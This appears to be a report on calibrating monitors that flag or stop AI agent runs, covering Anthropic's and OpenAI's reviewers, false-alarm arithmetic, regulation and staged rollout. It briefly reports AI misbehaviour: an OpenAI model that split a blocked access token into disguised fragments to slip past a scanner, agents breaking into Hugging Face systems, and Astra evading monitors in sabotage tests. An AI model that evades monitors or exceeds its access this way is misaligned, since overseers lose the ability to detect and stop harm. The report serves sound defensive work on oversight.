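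A false-positive rate of 0.4% per action would be too high if every refusal ended the run. If errors were independent, 33% of good runs with 100 reviewed actions would contain at least one false alarm. Most refusals would also be mistakes if fewer than about one in 200 reviewed actions were dangerous. Anthropic therefore returns the refusal to the agent and tells it to find a safer way, so after a false alarm the agent usually has to retry only once.

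The run stops only after three refusals in a row or 20 in total. A person then takes over, or, if the agent is running without a user interface, the software ends the process. Independent errors would almost never stop a good run, which would need about 5,000 reviewed actions to collect 20 false refusals on average. But if the classifier misjudges a step that the task requires, the agent may have three similar commands refused in a row, so that a single mistake stops the run. Anthropic does not report how often this happens.

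### How well people review the same commands

In August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default for several subscription plans. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) supports the decision with an experiment on 1,053 paid testers. During a coding session, the software replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused the command, while auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). The testers' refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests.

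At the baseline costs in the previous section, where a review cost 5, a reviewer who misses 86% of bad runs is never worth consulting. That miss rate is probably too pessimistic for alerts, because a rare alarm may get more attention than permission requests, which arrive constantly and mostly concern safe commands. According to Anthropic, users reject only 3% of permission requests but 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval. The testers also worked in a test environment, where a mistake could not damage their own projects.

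The experiment covers only half of the trade-off, because Anthropic does not report how many safe commands the testers refused or how many auto mode would have blocked in the same sessions. Anthropic also cites the payroll company Gusto as evidence that auto mode works without slowing legitimate tasks. About 10% of sessions there included a refusal, but we cannot tell whether auto mode slowed legitimate tasks without knowing how many of those refusals were correct.

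Evidence from real sessions agrees with the experiment but is weaker. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work. Anthropic still recommends manual review of sensitive changes to production systems.

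### OpenAI's reviewer for single actions

OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, has a similar reviewer. Codex normally works in a sandbox, a restricted environment that limits which files and networks it can reach. When it asks to act outside the sandbox, a second agent approves or refuses the request. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the workload with 10,000 actions from internal use. Of these, 9,280 stayed in the sandbox and 720 went to the reviewer, which refused 7. Codex then found a safer way in 4 cases and stopped to ask the user in the other 3.

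The reviewer approved 99.1% of the requests that users had approved. If all of those requests were safe, its false-positive rate was 0.9% per reviewed action. But users approve many requests without reading them, so some may have been dangerous, and refusing those would have been correct. Across all actions, including those that never needed review, it refused 0.07%.

Recall was 90.3% on synthetic cases in which the agent exceeded its instructions. On synthetic attacks that used hidden instructions to run code, steal secrets or upload data, recall was 99.3%, but it fell to 90.2% when Trębacz and colleagues included attacks that deleted or altered data. They say most of the additional misses were not serious enough to block.

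An evaluation that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs gives some support. Trajectory Labs tried 72 attacks ten times each. The attacks succeeded against a Codex agent in 19% of attempts when the agent had full access and in 5.8% with Auto-review. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode. But these attacks hardly tested Anthropic's classifier, because even without auto mode they succeeded against Anthropic's latest models only 0.09% of the time on average.

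According to OpenAI's user documentation, *Auto-review*, the software aborts the agent's current turn after the reviewer issues three refusals in a row, or ten in the last 50 reviews. A user can override a refusal to allow one retry of that exact action, but the reviewer checks the retry and may still refuse it.

### OpenAI's monitors for whole runs

Reviewing single actions can miss harm that an agent spreads over several steps. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model in internal use that was blocked when a scanner detected an access token. The model then split the token into two disguised fragments and rejoined them when its program ran. OpenAI paused access to the model and built a monitor that follows the whole run. The monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who can let the run continue if the alarm was false.

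OpenAI tested this by replaying a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. It reports that the new safeguards caught "considerably more" of the misaligned actions and that the remaining misses were all low-severity, but it gives no rates. One of those misses was a command that would have ended every process the model had permission to end in its environment, but it timed out before it could run. Because the severity rating depends partly on such luck, it is a poor guide to how serious the next miss will be.

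The rule for internal training and testing became stricter after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in July. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes classifiers that read the model's internal activations at every token and pass suspicious cases to slower automated investigators. For the most serious alarms, the system pages staff, who are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

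OpenAI also aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the monitoring system surfacing the activity. If both steps take the full time, an agent could continue for an hour before the alert goes out. The monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computation as the inference it monitors.

OpenAI extended this kind of monitoring to customers with GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) states that it covers all external use in which the model has tools. The response to a flag depends on the product, according to OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring*, written for developers, and the help page OpenAI's *Why was my chat paused or ended as a precaution?*

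| Where the agent runs | Response to a flag | Can the run continue? |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT or Codex, in most cases | Pause, with an explanation for the user | Yes, if the user allows it and the option is available |
| Mobile, or an account for which OpenAI retains no data | The conversation may end | No |
| Responses API, with a feature that links requests in a conversation | OpenAI blocks further requests | No |
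| Responses API, without such a feature | Alert to the customer, if the customer has set this up | Yes, OpenAI does not stop it |
| Chat Completions API | None, because this monitor does not cover it | Yes |

In the API, the division between alerts and automatic stops depends on whether OpenAI can recognise a later request as part of the same conversation. A customer could therefore turn a stop into an alert, perhaps without noticing, by changing how its software stores the conversation. The division in this table does not follow the certainty of the alarm or the size of the harm.

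The monitor also runs alongside the agent without holding each action for a check, so a harmful action may be complete before the stop. OpenAI warns that stopping a request doesn't undo earlier actions, and advises developers to keep human approval for consequential ones. It acknowledges that the monitor can miss problems and flag legitimate work, but gives no rates. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) adds that the monitor may stop some long agent tasks by mistake, as one would expect if false alarms add up over a run.

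Recall may also be lower against a model that tries to evade detection. The OpenAI system card reports that, in an adversarial test, Astra could sometimes evade the internal monitors when testers asked it to carry out sabotage. OpenAI also found that Astra generally respected safety limits more often than its predecessor.

### What official texts require

Official texts mainly call for the ability to stop an AI system, not for a detector of a given accuracy. In August 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published guidance on emergency controls. According to the Gulf News opinion article *Payments, customer records and connected services need controls that work in practice*, the NCSC advises that stopping an agent's own processes may not be enough, and that an operator may also need to restrict network access and cut the links between agents and the infrastructure that runs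 their models. The NCSC also recommends watching for attempts to gain wider access, but the article gives no threshold for acting on them.

In the United States, two members of Congress introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in July. According to IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated*, the bill would require developers of the most powerful systems to maintain the technical capability to halt them. A Senate bill announced in September proposes an "emergency button". Neither description includes a detection threshold. IT Brew also asks who would have the authority to press the button when a company uses AI inside another company's software.

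Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires that the people assigned to oversee a high-risk AI system be able to intervene or halt it safely with a stop button or similar procedure. They must also be able to monitor the system for anomalies, but the article sets no minimum recall or maximum false-positive rate. A manual switch like CrowdStrike's could provide the stop function without an automatic detector.

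California's governor, Gavin Newsom, has asked experts for recommendations on emergency shutoffs for the most advanced models, including independent checks of the shutoffs' effectiveness. Such checks could show whether a shutoff works when triggered, but not how often a detector would trigger it by mistake.

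## Which thresholds suit a production monitor?

Official texts and product descriptions rarely give an acceptable error rate, so a production team has to work one out from its own traffic. A false-positive rate that looks small on a test set can cause tens of thousands of mistaken stops on a busy service.

### The three tiers at a million runs

Suppose a service handles one million runs, of which 5% wander and the rest are good. At the rates Vicentino measured, the termination tier would stop 35,000 of the 50,000 wandering runs and 47,500 of the 950,000 good ones, so only 42% of its stops would be correct. The advisory tier would raise 325,000 alerts, of which 12% would be correct.

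| Share of runs that wander | Tier | Wandering runs flagged | Good runs flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Advisory | 40,000 | 285,000 | 12% |
| 5% | Termination | 35,000 | 47,500 | 42% |
| 1% | Advisory | 8,000 | 297,000 | 2.6% |
| 1% | Termination | 7,000 | 49,500 | 12% |

When 1% of runs wander, the termination tier stops seven good runs for every wandering one. If an operator's agents improve and wander a fifth as often, the same detector stops about a fifth as many wandering runs but about the same number of good ones, because nearly all runs are good either way.

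Vicentino estimates that a monitor would terminate "thousands" of successful runs over millions of runs, but a 5% false-positive rate means tens of thousands per million. His 40 good runs are too few to estimate the rate precisely. The 95% interval is 0.6% to 17%, or about 6,000 to 160,000 mistaken stops per million. The calculation also leaves out runs that fail in other ways.

### Tightening the entropy threshold

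Vicentino suggests a stricter threshold on the entropy detector for operators who want fewer mistaken stops. On his runs, however, lowering the threshold from 0.45 to 0.40 halved recall and left the measured false-positive rate at 2.5%. Over the same million runs with 5% wandering, both settings would stop 23,750 good runs, but the stricter one would stop only 12,500 wandering runs instead of 25,000. Precision would fall from 51% to 34%, so a larger share of the stops would be mistaken.

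The true false-positive rate may still be lower at 0.40 than at 0.45. It cannot be higher, because every run with an entropy below 0.40 is also below 0.45. But with 40 good runs, the measured rate can only change in steps of 2.5 percentage points, and each step means 23,750 good runs flagged per million. If the stricter threshold halved the true rate to 1.25%, the one good run flagged at 0.45 would still have an even chance of being below 0.40, so Vicentino's result would be unsurprising. A test would then need about 240 good runs for a 95% chance of including at least one with an entropy between the two thresholds.

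### From a budget to a threshold

The false-positive budget that Vicentino recommends is probably easier to agree in runs per day than as a percentage, because the people who own the service can picture 20 lost runs more easily than a rate of 0.2%. If the service handles $N$ runs a day, a share $\pi$ of them are bad, and the operator accepts $B$ mistaken stops a day, the largest allowed false-positive rate is

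$$f_{\max} = \frac{B}{N(1-\pi)}.$$

If a service handles 10,000 runs a day and 5% of them wander, 9,500 are good. If the operator allows at most 20 mistaken stops a day, the detector's false positive rate can be no higher than 20/9,500, or 0.21%.

For alerts, the limit is the number of reviews that people can complete. If they can handle $C$ alerts a day, and the detector has recall $r$ and false-positive rate $f$, then

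$$N\pi r + N(1-\pi)f \le C.$$

With a capacity of 200 reviews, this becomes $500r + 9{,}500f \le 200$. Correct alerts also use up capacity, so even with a perfect detector, people could review only 40% of the wandering runs. At 30% recall, correct alerts take 150 reviews and leave 50 for false ones, which allows a false-positive rate of 0.53%. The budget of 20 and the capacity of 200 are invented, and each operator has to choose its own.

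The last step is to find the recall at each limit. None of Vicentino's settings qualifies for automatic termination in this example. The lowest nonzero false-positive rate he measured, 2.5%, would stop about 240 good runs a day, twelve times the number allowed. The termination pair, as measured, would mistakenly stop about 475. The after-run text detector had no false alarms, but 40 good runs are too few to show a rate below 0.21%, and the detector can't stop a run because it works only after the run ends. The service should therefore start with alerts only.

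For alerts, the table shows how many wandering runs people would find each day if they reviewed up to 200 alerts, chosen at random.

| Setting | Alerts per day | Precision | Wandering runs found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text, after the run | 175 | 100% | 175 |
| Entropy below 0.45 | 488 | 51% | 103 |
| Termination pair | 825 | 42% | 85 |
| Entropy below 0.40 | 363 | 34% | 69 |
| Advisory pair | 3,250 | 12% | 25 |
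| No detector | – | – | 10 |

The advisory pair has the highest recall, 80%, but reviewers following its alerts would find only 25 of the 500 wandering runs (5%). When people can review so few runs, precision matters more than recall. The order in the table is uncertain, though, because the text detector was tested on only 40 good runs. If its true false-positive rate were 8.8%, which so small a sample can't rule out, 200 reviews would find about 35 wandering runs instead of 175. The advisory pair also gave some of its warnings 15 turns early, and an early alert can save more than a late one.

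*Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) follows the same logic when it compares monitors for misuse of agents. It reports recall under a fixed limit on the false-positive rate instead of an F1 score. The limit is 10%, which may be reasonable for comparing monitors, but in the example it would produce about 950 false alarms a day, nearly five times what the 200 reviews could cover.

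### What different budgets buy

Operators should measure recall at several review budgets before choosing one, because recall may not rise evenly as the budget grows. The budget is the share of clean sessions that the detectors may send to a person. *Agentic Commerce Bench* (Srivastava and Paul, 2026) tested fraud detectors on simulated payments by agents and refitted them to four budgets.

| Review budget | Recall |
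|---|---|
| 1% | 26% |
| 5% | 44% |
| 10% | 44% |
| 20% | 69% |

On a service with 10,000 mostly clean sessions a day, raising the false-positive budget from 5% to 10% would allow about 500 more false alerts a day with no measured gain in recall.

Srivastava and Paul also set separate false-positive budgets for two responses, 10% for review and 1% for blocking a payment. They applied both to the combined score of all seven detectors. Giving each detector its own 10% budget would have sent 47% of clean sessions to review, which is direct evidence for setting one budget for the whole system.

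Sometimes no usable threshold fits the false-positive budget. In three repetitions of Srivastava and Paul's test, the system blocked 0.9%, 1.9% and 1.5% of clean sessions, so it exceeded the 1% budget twice. They accepted the excess because many clean sessions shared the highest score, and any threshold strict enough to stay within the budget would have blocked nothing. *PrefixGuard* reports that, at a 10% budget, 25 of 48 monitors raised no alert on any test run because too many successful runs had reached the highest risk level. An operator should decide in advance whether to exceed the budget or accept a detector that raises no alerts. For automatic termination, the second choice is safer, although that is a judgement about which error is worse and no experiment has tested it.

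### Reviewers as a limit

At five minutes per alert, reviewing the advisory pair's 3,250 alerts a day would take 271 hours, or 34 people working full time. If the operator has fewer reviewers, those reviewers will probably leave alerts unread or approve them without much thought.

In *VeriWeave Govern*, Mohsenzadegan, Tavakkoli and Kyamakya (2026) describe their system, which checks each action an agent proposes against fixed rules and then allows it, denies it or sends it to a person. They warn that too many reviews of low-risk cases can lead teams to bypass the system or approve actions mechanically. Data from Claude Code users support the warning about bypassing. According to Anthropic, 62% of users had bypassed permission prompts or told the software to stop asking about shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with the prompts bypassed. These users were approving their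 own agent's work, so paid reviewers may behave differently.

Review can also cost more than the payments it protects. The median payment in Srivastava and Paul's production data was $0.007. If a review costs $1, as they assume, running the detectors costs 7.2 times the value of the payments. At $0.10 per review, the ratio is still 1.3. With a $1 review, the cost about equals the value of the payments when the median payment is roughly $0.05.

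They conclude that a person should examine an agent once enough evidence against it has accumulated, instead of examining each payment. The same approach could work for wandering. If 60 alerts in a day concern the same kind of task, one engineer could read a few of them and fix the prompt or tool that caused all 60.

### How many good runs a test needs

If a detector's true false-positive rate is $f$, the probability that it raises no false alarm in $n$ independent good runs is $(1-f)^n$. Setting this probability to 5% gives the highest rate still reasonably compatible with a clean result:

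$$f = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

The 3 is the natural logarithm of 20, rounded up from 2.996. If a test produces no false alarms in 300 good runs, the false-alarm rate is at most 1%, with 95% confidence. Lowering that bound to 0.1% takes 3,000 good runs without a false alarm. These bounds are one-sided. The upper end of a two-sided 95% interval is slightly higher, about $3.7/n$. Each false alarm in the test increases the number of runs needed.

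| False alarms in the test | Good runs needed to show at most 1% | Good runs needed to show at most 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300 | 3,000 |
| 1 | 475 | 4,750 |
| 2 | 630 | 6,300 |
| 5 | 1,050 | 10,500 |

Srivastava and Paul apply the rule to one of their detectors, which flagged none of 80 legitimate explanations by an agent. They report a false positive rate of at most 3.8% rather than zero.

The same calculation limits how strict a threshold an operator can set with confidence. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) requires at least 59 good cases to set a threshold for a 5% limit and 29 for a 10% limit. One set of web tasks had only 23, so the monitor could not fire, and Gao does not count the resulting zero false alarms as a success.

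The minimum of 300 good runs is enough only for a detector whose false-alarm rate is far below the 1% limit. A detector with a true rate of 0.1% has a 74% chance of getting through 300 good runs without a false alarm, but at 0.5% the chance is only 22%. A fairer test would use 1,950 good runs and allow up to 12 false alarms. Passing it would still confirm the 1% limit with 95% confidence, and a detector with a true rate of 0.5% would pass about 81% of the time.

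A large service can usually collect enough runs quickly. In the example with 10,000 runs a day, checking the 0.21% limit requires about 1,420 good runs without a false alarm, which the service collects in under four hours. A service with 100 runs a day would need a month to collect the 3,000 good runs that a 0.1% limit requires, and might change its model before then.

Independent cases are harder to collect. A scheduled agent that does the same job 1,000 times provides much less evidence than 1,000 different jobs, because the detector will probably treat the repeated runs alike. Gao therefore counts all attempts at the same task as one case. A few hours of traffic may also contain an unusual mix of tasks, so a sensible rule of thumb is to collect at least a full week of traffic, even if the count is reached sooner.

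Checking false positives takes less labelling than checking recall. An operator only has to examine the flagged runs, count the good ones, and divide by the approximate number of good runs in the traffic. To check recall, the operator also has to look for missed runs among all the unflagged ones. Suppose the termination pair misses 150 wandering runs among 9,175 unflagged ones. A random sample of 500 unflagged runs would contain about eight of them, which is compatible with any recall from 55% to 85%. Recall is easy to measure for wandering because a script can check every finished log for a missing call to the finish tool, but harmful runs have no such marker.

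### Why thresholds need held-out data

A threshold chosen and tested on the same runs will look better than it is. Suppose six detectors each have a true false-positive rate of 5% and make independent mistakes. The chance that at least one of them raises no false alarm on 40 good runs is 56%. A team that picks that detector would report a false-positive rate of 0% when the true rate is 5%. Using separate runs to train the detector, set the threshold and test it avoids this problem, as long as the test runs are used only once.

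Attempts at the same task should stay in the same set, because a detector may otherwise recognise the task. Overlap does not always distort the results much. In one of Gao's tests, removing the 207 of 969 test requests that had also appeared in the training data lowered recall at the 5% setting only from 72% to 71%.

A threshold set on separate data can still fail if those data differ from live traffic. Gao set a threshold using 100 good cases from AgentDojo, a benchmark in which malicious text tries to redirect an agent, and calculated with 95% confidence that the false-positive rate was below 8.9%. On new tasks from the same benchmark, the monitor flagged 14 of 75 good cases, or 18.7%. If both sets had come from the same distribution, a result this bad would have occurred about once in 570 tests. The guarantee failed because the new tasks differed from the old ones, even though the model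 and software were the same. An operator should repeat the test on live traffic before relying on a threshold from a benchmark.

### When to recalibrate

A new model is the clearest reason to recalibrate the thresholds, since Dubey's monitor flagged 75% of healthy runs after the model changed. Renaming or merging tools is another reason, because it directly changes tool-use entropy. Changing how often the system retries a task also matters, because false alarms add up over the attempts.

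A detector's false positive rate can change when the mix of tasks shifts, even if no one changes the software. Suppose a detector flags 1% of good runs on easy tasks and 8% on hard ones. If a tenth of the good runs are on hard tasks, the overall false positive rate is 1.7%. If that share grows to 40%, the rate rises to 3.8%. An operator can notice this by tracking alarms per thousand runs separately for each type of task. A rise in alarms may also mean that more runs are going wrong, so someone has to read a sample of the flagged runs before changing the threshold.

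*Detectors*, from the agent-monitoring tool Dunetrace, describes a check that flags any run with more than twice the usual number of steps. The usual number is the 75th percentile of up to 50 recent successful runs by the same version of the same agent. After a version change, the check flags nothing until there are ten such runs. Waiting is the right default, but ten runs are too few to set a strict limit. *Streaming Failure Forecasting* reports a similar problem in its tests on real robots, where five calibration runs were too few to set a threshold for a 10% false-alarm rate.

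Dunetrace also lets operators set thresholds for each agent. In its example, the loop detector for a web-research agent allows more repeated calls than the default, because search agents repeat queries for good reasons. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (2026), a survey of agents that run computer networks and cloud services, likewise treats the risk level at which an agent must stop as a setting to calibrate for each deployment. No single threshold suits every service, because services differ in their base rate, tasks, budget and number of reviewers.

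### Staged rollout

Mohsenzadegan and colleagues recommend introducing their rule checker in four stages:

1. **Observe.** The system logs actions and blocks nothing.
2. **Shadow.** The system also computes a decision for each action, and reviewers examine the cases where it differs from existing practice.
3. **Selective enforcement.** The system enforces its decisions for well-understood types of action, and sends ambiguous ones to a person.
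4. **Broad enforcement.** Coverage expands once the team understands the changed decisions, the review load and how it will handle incidents.

The stages are advice, since Mohsenzadegan and colleagues tested the rule checker but did not compare this rollout with any other. Their test shows why a shadow stage is useful. Two people independently judged 150 invented cases and agreed that 80 of the actions should be allowed. The rule checker sent 30 of those 80 to a person for review. It allowed nothing that the two judges would have stopped, so the problem would have appeared only as many needless reviews.

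A termination detector scores whole runs instead of single actions, but the stages carry over with small changes.

| Stage | What the detector does | What to measure |
|---|---|---|
| Observe | Nothing, while the operator logs runs and outcomes | Base rate, number of good runs, types of task |
| Shadow | Scores live runs without acting | False-positive rate and its upper bound, alarms per day, lead time |
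| Selective enforcement | Alerts people, and stops runs automatically on one or two types of task | Review waiting time, share of alerts confirmed, good runs stopped |
| Broad enforcement | Stops runs on every type of task that has passed its own test | The same measures, after each change of model, tools or task mix |

Lead time is worth measuring in shadow mode because it determines whether an alert can help. Pramod and colleagues count an alarm as timely only if it comes after the agent's first harmful commitment and before the attacker's goal is complete. The median length of this window was 10 messages when a user split a harmful request into harmless-looking parts, but only 2 when malicious text reached the agent through a tool. A person would seldom respond within two messages, so an alert for an attack through a tool would have to pause the run.

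Measuring each type of task separately also matters, because an acceptable average could hide frequent false alarms for one group of users. In Gao's AgentDojo test, a monitor that read only the visible text flagged 2.7% of good cases at its 5% setting. Both false alarms were on tasks that used the workplace chat program Slack, where the false-alarm rate was 14%, though two cases are weak evidence of a pattern.

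Before changing a threshold, a team can score a fixed set of past runs with the old and new settings and read the runs whose outcome would change. Mohsenzadegan and colleagues suggest this comparison for changes to their rules. The comparison takes little work and can reveal a mistake before it affects any live run.

### Moving a detector between alerts and automatic stops

Dunetrace starts each custom detector in shadow mode and advises letting it send live alerts once its precision exceeds 80%. This rule is useful, but a few alarms are not enough to estimate precision reliably. Nine correct alarms out of ten are compatible with a true precision as low as 56%. Even if every alarm is correct, it takes 14 to show with 95% confidence that precision is above 80%.

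The limit is also too strict for some alerts, because an alert that is correct one time in ten can be worth reviewing when a bad run could do serious harm. It is too loose for some automatic stops, since even 80% precision could exceed the false-positive budget. If 5% of 10,000 daily runs wander and the detector catches 70% of them, 80% precision means about 88 mistaken stops a day.

A budget is a better trigger for automatic stopping. The table lists five conditions a detector should meet before it ends runs to save money, and the support for each.

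| Condition | Support |
|---|---|
| The upper bound on its false-positive rate is below the limit set by the budget | Arithmetic |
| It met that limit on live runs that played no part in setting the threshold | Evidence, including Gao's failed guarantee on AgentDojo |
| It fires early enough to save a useful share of the run | Arithmetic |
| No type of task has a much higher false-positive rate than the rest | Judgement, with weak evidence from Gao's Slack cases |
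| A milder response, such as a message to the agent, has already failed on that run | Judgement, based on one small experiment with 20 wandering runs |

Once a detector ends runs automatically, its false positives become hard to see, because nobody learns how the stopped runs would have ended. The operator can solve this by letting a random tenth of the flagged runs continue and recording their outcomes. This uses some of the tokens the detector was meant to save. It is unsuitable for runs that might do harm, which should pause for human review instead.

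The outcomes of these runs can also determine when to move the detector back to alerts. Suppose it flags 20 good runs a day, exactly the budget, and a tenth of them are allowed to continue. The operator would see about 14 successful flagged runs a week. If the operator turns off automatic stopping whenever the weekly count reaches 21, chance would trigger this rule in about 5% of weeks. If the false-positive rate doubled, the rule would have about a 93% chance of triggering in the first full week. A smaller service would need to count over a longer period.

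The detector should go back to shadow mode as soon as the model or the set of tools changes. At Dubey's false-alarm rate of 75%, letting it keep stopping runs for a week until the count is in would end about 45,000 good runs in the example service.
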